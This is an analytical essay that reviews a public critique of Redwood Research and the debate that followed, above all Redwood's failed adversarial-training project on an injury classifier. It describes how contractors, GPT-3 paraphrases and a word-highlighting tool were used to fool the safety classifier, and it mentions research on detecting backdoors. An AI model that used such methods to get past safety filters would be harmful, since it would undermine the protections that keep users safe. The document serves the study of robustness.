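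Shlegeris and Greenblatt later explained why they had lost enthusiasm for the programme. By the end of 2022 they didn't feel they were advancing the field, which had itself made little progress. Earlier papers had led them to think that researchers understood models better than was the case, though Greenblatt said they might have read the papers carelessly. When they listed problems that understanding a model's internals might solve, they could usually find an easier way to solve them. In a later project on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple methods worked better than the sophisticated ones they tried, some of which were related to causal scrubbing. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability may be worth doing, but for different reasons from Redwood's original ones.

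Nanda has lowered his hopes for interpretability too. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that its most ambitious form was probably dead. So others in the field shared some of Redwood's disappointment, and the interpretability work Omega preferred might have disappointed as well. Redwood has since changed its research programme.

### Whether Redwood should have published more

Omega had heard that Redwood did much of its research to decide what to work on next. Such research can be valuable even when it fails, but other labs can learn from it only if someone writes it up. Omega had also heard that some of Redwood's leaders thought other safety organisations' papers made false claims, and guessed that this made them wary of publishing weak work.

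FayLadybug thought that Redwood already published a normal amount for the research it did, that its papers were unusually thorough, and that pushing for more would lower their quality. Omega accepted that the amount might be right, but was mainly concerned that Redwood had released causal scrubbing, which Redwood considered its most important work, only as Alignment Forum posts. Omega wanted a more rigorous version in academic format, which machine-learning researchers would be more likely to find, cite and correct.

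The causal scrubbing post is some evidence for this. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already developed a related academic method called causal abstraction. Redwood's researchers knew that work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but they forgot to cite it. Later commenters disagreed about how different the two methods are. An academic reviewer would probably have noticed the missing citation and asked for a comparison.

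Nanda supported putting preprints online, which he thought took little effort, but said that seriously aiming for a conference took more than the 10–20% of a project that Omega had estimated. He saw the main drawback as having to reshape the results into a story that reviewers would like, which he thought had little to do with good interpretability research. He wasn't convinced that getting his own paper into a conference had been a good use of time. He also thought that Distill, an online journal that had put great effort into clear, high-quality interpretability articles, had failed to influence academia.

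Omega replied that wasted work, such as reformatting or running an experiment only to satisfy a reviewer, had taken up no more than 5% of their projects, and that the rest often made the results clearer and more rigorous. They pointed to Nanda's research, which was much more detailed as a paper than as a blog post. They also expected most of the interpretability work relevant to safety to come from outside safety organisations, because many more people work there. Nanda thought the safety community had done well over half of it, weighted by importance. If he is right, Redwood had less to gain from academic readers.

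By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mainly about conferences. Both wanted clear write-ups and thought preprints were worthwhile. By that shared standard, Redwood should have released causal scrubbing as a preprint, whatever it decided about peer review.

### The unanswered questions about Redwood and its funder

Omega thought Redwood could neglect outside readers because its main funder didn't need papers to judge it. Open Philanthropy's staff worked in the same building, knew people at Redwood and could ask about unpublished research. This may have given them a better view of Redwood than any outsider had. But outsiders couldn't check the staff's judgement, which made the personal relationships between the two organisations more important.

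Nobody from Redwood or Open Philanthropy answered the commenter who asked about those relationships in the thread. Open Philanthropy could have said, without naming anyone, whether staff with personal ties to Redwood had stayed out of the decisions. Because it didn't, readers can't tell whether it handled the conflict properly.

FayLadybug's defence of the board seat has merit, because a director can see problems that are missing from a grant report. But it covers only the board seat, which exists so that the funder can oversee its money. A personal relationship doesn't serve that purpose and can make a grantmaker less willing to turn down a grant. Omega does not appear to have written the promised comment about the board seat.

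## Whether Redwood's failures came from a lack of expertise

Omega's main example of an avoidable failure was Redwood's first research project, on adversarial training. Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising". They thought Redwood could probably have saved a lot of time and money by reading more earlier research and talking to specialists, and they partly blamed Redwood's shortage of senior researchers.

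### The injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. One language model writes possible sentences. A second model, the classifier, scores how likely each one is to contain an injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold. The injuries stood in for the kind of mistake that a powerful AI system must not make even once.

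Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 contractor-labelled examples, most of them harmless. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed. Next, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

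| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier became about twice as hard to fool but no better on ordinary stories, where it had only two misses to begin with, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Redwood also found that it could set a very strict threshold. The final filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters liked its output almost as much as unfiltered text.

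In September 2022 the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, published a franker account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz 2022). He wrote that the aim had been a system that never produced an injury, as far as Redwood could tell, and that "we fell well short of that target". After the paper came out, Thomas had used the tool to look for a blatant failure, and in about 40 minutes he had a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

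Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. He didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work, because mistakes in the training could explain the poor results. This makes the project harder to defend, since other labs would at least have learned something about the method from a well-run attempt that failed.

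### Whether the failure was predictable

Omega argued mainly from research on images. They cited RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by how well they resist attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best classifier was right less than half the time when an attacker made barely visible changes. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had worked on such defences for almost a decade. Redwood had taken on a harder problem, so Omega would have expected the project to fail without a major new insight.

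Jacob Steinhardt replied that people could tell a similar story about any ambitious project after it failed. He said researchers often try to show that something works when others think it won't, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He agreed that a random machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he wouldn't have taken that as a reason to avoid it. He blamed the execution instead, saying Redwood could have realised much sooner that its particular approaches were unlikely to work, and then tried others or moved to interpretability earlier.

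Steinhardt gives a good defence of trying the idea, but a project that will probably fail should start small. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later recounted that everyone at Redwood, about six people, worked on this project at first. More technical staff joined over the first six months, before the team shrank to four.

Omega answered that they had not meant to criticise the choice of problem. They had wanted Redwood to bring a new approach to a question that many people had already studied, and thought that more reading or specialist advice might have produced one. They accepted that reading first can also make researchers dismiss ideas too easily, and so experiment and learn less. Another commenter recalled that only a year or so earlier, the standard complaint about AI safety researchers was that they were too theoretical and lacked hands-on experience.

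Steinhardt still disagreed, but his second comment contains some of the best evidence for Omega's view. He explained that the project had two ambitious goals. The first was to withstand inputs of any kind, and the second was to define failure by human judgement, whereas most earlier work used a mathematical definition. Redwood cared mainly about the first goal and had added the second somewhat arbitrarily, as he remembered it. He thought Redwood should have begun with the simplest case that tested the first.

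After the paper, Redwood tried simpler cases, with Steinhardt as an adviser. It stopped after several months of disappointing progress, and he thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two. He attributed some of the delay to the team not knowing the literature. For example, it spent a few weeks stuck on a problem equivalent to a standard, known one. He had the impression that Redwood had since started to care more about related work and would be a lot faster a second time.

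Thomas said that at the start the team had reviewed the literature, including the papers Omega linked to, and discussed the proposal with relevant experts. He admitted important mistakes but denied that Redwood had failed to understand the state of the field.

The paper gives him some support. It cites a 2018 article on unrestricted adversarial examples co-written by Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, so Redwood almost certainly knew the problem was hard. The paper also thanks researchers with relevant experience for comments on drafts, although those comments came too late to change the plan.

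Thomas and Steinhardt may both be right. Thomas was describing what the team read before the project began, and Steinhardt's example comes from the later work. A team can know that a problem is unsolved and still fail to recognise a standard difficulty when it meets one. People usually learn to recognise such difficulties by working in a field, so Steinhardt's example supports Omega's case for experienced staff better than their case for a longer literature review. Steinhardt was advising at the time and the work still took too long, which fits Omega's warning that part-time advisers couldn't fully replace senior researchers.

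Omega revised the passage after these exchanges. They now say that their main concern was not the choice of problem, and they credit Steinhardt with the point that Redwood could have changed course sooner. But they still call the failure wholly unsurprising and say that, without a major new insight, they would have expected it. The revision therefore leaves unclear whether they think Redwood should have started the project without first having that insight.

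### Which earlier research was the right comparison

A commenter called Dan H thought Omega had compared the project with the wrong research. He suggested looking instead at work that tested text models on examples people wrote to fool them. Meta and others had done similar projects before Redwood. He cited Adversarial NLI, a collection of such examples for testing whether a model understands what follows from a sentence.

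Thomas agreed that this was the right comparison. He named Adversarial NLI and Meta's Dynabench, a platform for collecting examples that fool models, as the main earlier work, and wondered whether there was any other. Dan H guessed there were about 100 papers. Thomas said he was working from memory, and the paper he co-wrote does cite several others, including one whose tool also highlighted important words. Even so, naming only two when there may have been about 100 doesn't support his claim that Redwood knew the field well.

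Thomas also said he had fooled Dynabench's model for judging whether text is positive or negative in about ten minutes by hand, but had needed Redwood's tools to fool its classifier. This is one person's experience with two different tasks, and much of the difference may come from the task, since Redwood's contractors needed 20 minutes on average to fool the classifier even before adversarial training. Dan H recalled that Redwood had started with an easier task, reached a higher level of reliability and pursued it more thoroughly. He agreed with another commenter that the project didn't duplicate earlier work, thought the approach had been underexplored, and was happy that Redwood had tried it.

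The comparison with earlier text projects weakens Omega's argument from RobustBench, but it doesn't suggest that Redwood was likely to succeed. According to Ziegler and colleagues, people could easily fool the models in most of those projects without any help. A researcher who knew this work could reasonably have expected Redwood to make progress, but not to eliminate failures.

Another commenter suggested that Redwood might have expected to do better because, as they understood it, the project aimed to eliminate only failures where the model probably knew the right answer. They gave the example of a story in which someone's "mitochondria were liberated", where a model might miss the implied harm because it didn't know enough biology. The commenter thought it had been plausible at the start that this restriction would make the task feasible, though the line hadn't turned out to be very clear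 in practice.

The experiment didn't make this distinction. Redwood counted any injury that the classifier passed as a failure, and the classifier was so small that it misunderstood many sentences. Ziegler later listed this among the things to change. He proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the model that writes the story, so that a model too weak to describe an injury would almost never fail. Redwood therefore had an idea that might have made the problem easier, but didn't build it into the task. The literature review Omega suggested would not obviously have fixed this.

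Ziegler gave two other reasons for the failure. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little practice on blatant ones. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat the same tricks. Someone who had run similar projects might have caught both problems early, since they concern the day-to-day running of an experiment.

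### Whether Redwood's researchers were too junior

Omega had treated four years at OpenAI as equal to a new PhD, which they called the usual minimum for research scientists at most major AI labs. FayLadybug disagreed, because the field is very new and many of its research scientists didn't start with a PhD in machine learning. Omega replied that DeepMind and Google Brain, then Google's other main AI lab, did expect one for many of these jobs. But they acknowledged that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic had PhDs in other subjects, and that a decent number at OpenAI had no PhD. This makes "most major AI labs" seem like an overstatement.

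Neel Nanda thought many PhD requirements were "gatekeeping nonsense". He would have notably more respect for someone who had spent four years at a top lab straight after an undergraduate degree than for a new PhD. An engineer who had worked in machine learning for more than five years and interviewed many job candidates completely agreed. The engineer said that new PhDs might have written only rushed code for their own papers and might not adapt well outside academia. But the engineer expected them to be good at searching the literature, a skill Omega thought Redwood lacked.

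Omega applied a different standard to themselves when they called one of their own authors senior for having more than four years' experience. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI before joining, and so would seem to qualify as senior too.

The dispute over PhDs has limited importance, because Redwood could still lack experience if its most experienced researcher had worked in the field for only a few years. Nanda, one of Redwood's main defenders, thought Redwood should give more priority to hiring people with machine-learning experience. He agreed with Omega on this much more strongly for adversarial training, the project that had failed, than for interpretability, where he thought standard experience could even teach bad habits.

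Another commenter asked what Redwood was supposed to do about it. Senior machine-learning researchers are among the scarcest people in AI safety, so the commenter thought advice to hire them was particularly hard to follow, and that advice to find good advisers probably was too. Daniel Filan replied that if the criticism was valid, people thinking of working with Redwood or funding it could act on it. A funder, for instance, could give less money until Redwood had hired someone experienced. Omega had also suggested a broader group of advisers, including interpretability experts from outside the safety community, who may be easier to find than senior people who already work on safety.

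Omega claimed that Redwood had made the shortage worse by dismissing some of its more experienced researchers. The commenter who had mentioned the scarcity of senior staff replied that employers learn a lot about people once they start work, so the dismissals didn't necessarily show a bias against experience. Dawn Drescher asked whether Redwood had fired the researchers or they had quit. Omega said that, to their knowledge, Redwood had let the researchers go, and that Omega had removed some names from an earlier draft to protect anonymity. Without names or a reply from Redwood, readers can't tell whether it lost good researchers or corrected hiring mistakes.

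### Shlegeris as a researcher

Omega wrote that Shlegeris had three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine-learning research. He had also spent two years as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation that did mostly conceptual work. Drescher thought Shlegeris's LinkedIn profile showed more than ten years of engineering. Omega replied that they were counting only substantive jobs, such as those at PayPal and Triplebyte.

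Steinhardt judged Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine-learning PhDs, and comparable to a research scientist at a top machine-learning university. He thought Shlegeris was very strong conceptually but weaker than those PhDs at empirical machine learning. He also thought Shlegeris would do best if he worked with a good empirical researcher or gained more experience himself. Some of Omega's contributors changed their view of Shlegeris as a result, although the critique still describes his background the same way.

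Steinhardt had worked with Redwood, so he had firsthand knowledge of Shlegeris's abilities beyond his credentials, but as Redwood's adviser he was not a neutral judge. His assessment also supports part of Omega's complaint, because adversarial training is empirical work, and by this friendly account that was the weakest area for Shlegeris, one of Redwood's two leaders.

### What Redwood's leaders said later

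In the podcast, Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He thought Redwood had suffered from a lot of conceptual confusion, and should have tried to publish something sooner and set a lower bar for success. The first announcement had also made the results sound better than they were. Several people complained, and Shlegeris found Holden Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful. Ziegler's September 2022 post included an apology for the misleading impression.

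Shlegeris also regretted how little influence the work had had. Anthropic later developed constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. Shlegeris thought this work strongly resembled Redwood's project, but Ethan Perez, who had commented on a draft of Redwood's paper, told him the paper hadn't influenced it much. Shlegeris thought the main difference was that Redwood had used a "dumb and fake" definition of failure. Greenblatt thought Redwood could perhaps have built a version of Anthropic's system in 2022 or 2023. If so, Omega was too pessimistic about this line of research, and Redwood's mistake was to choose an artificial task and demand near-perfection on it.

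Greenblatt also said that many of the mistakes in the interpretability work that followed came from "just generically not being very good researchers". He meant that the team had poor instincts about which ideas to pursue first, how to produce a simple first version and when to give up. He didn't think they could have fixed this by reading the right blog post. An experienced researcher working there full-time might have helped, though, especially with the decision to stop.
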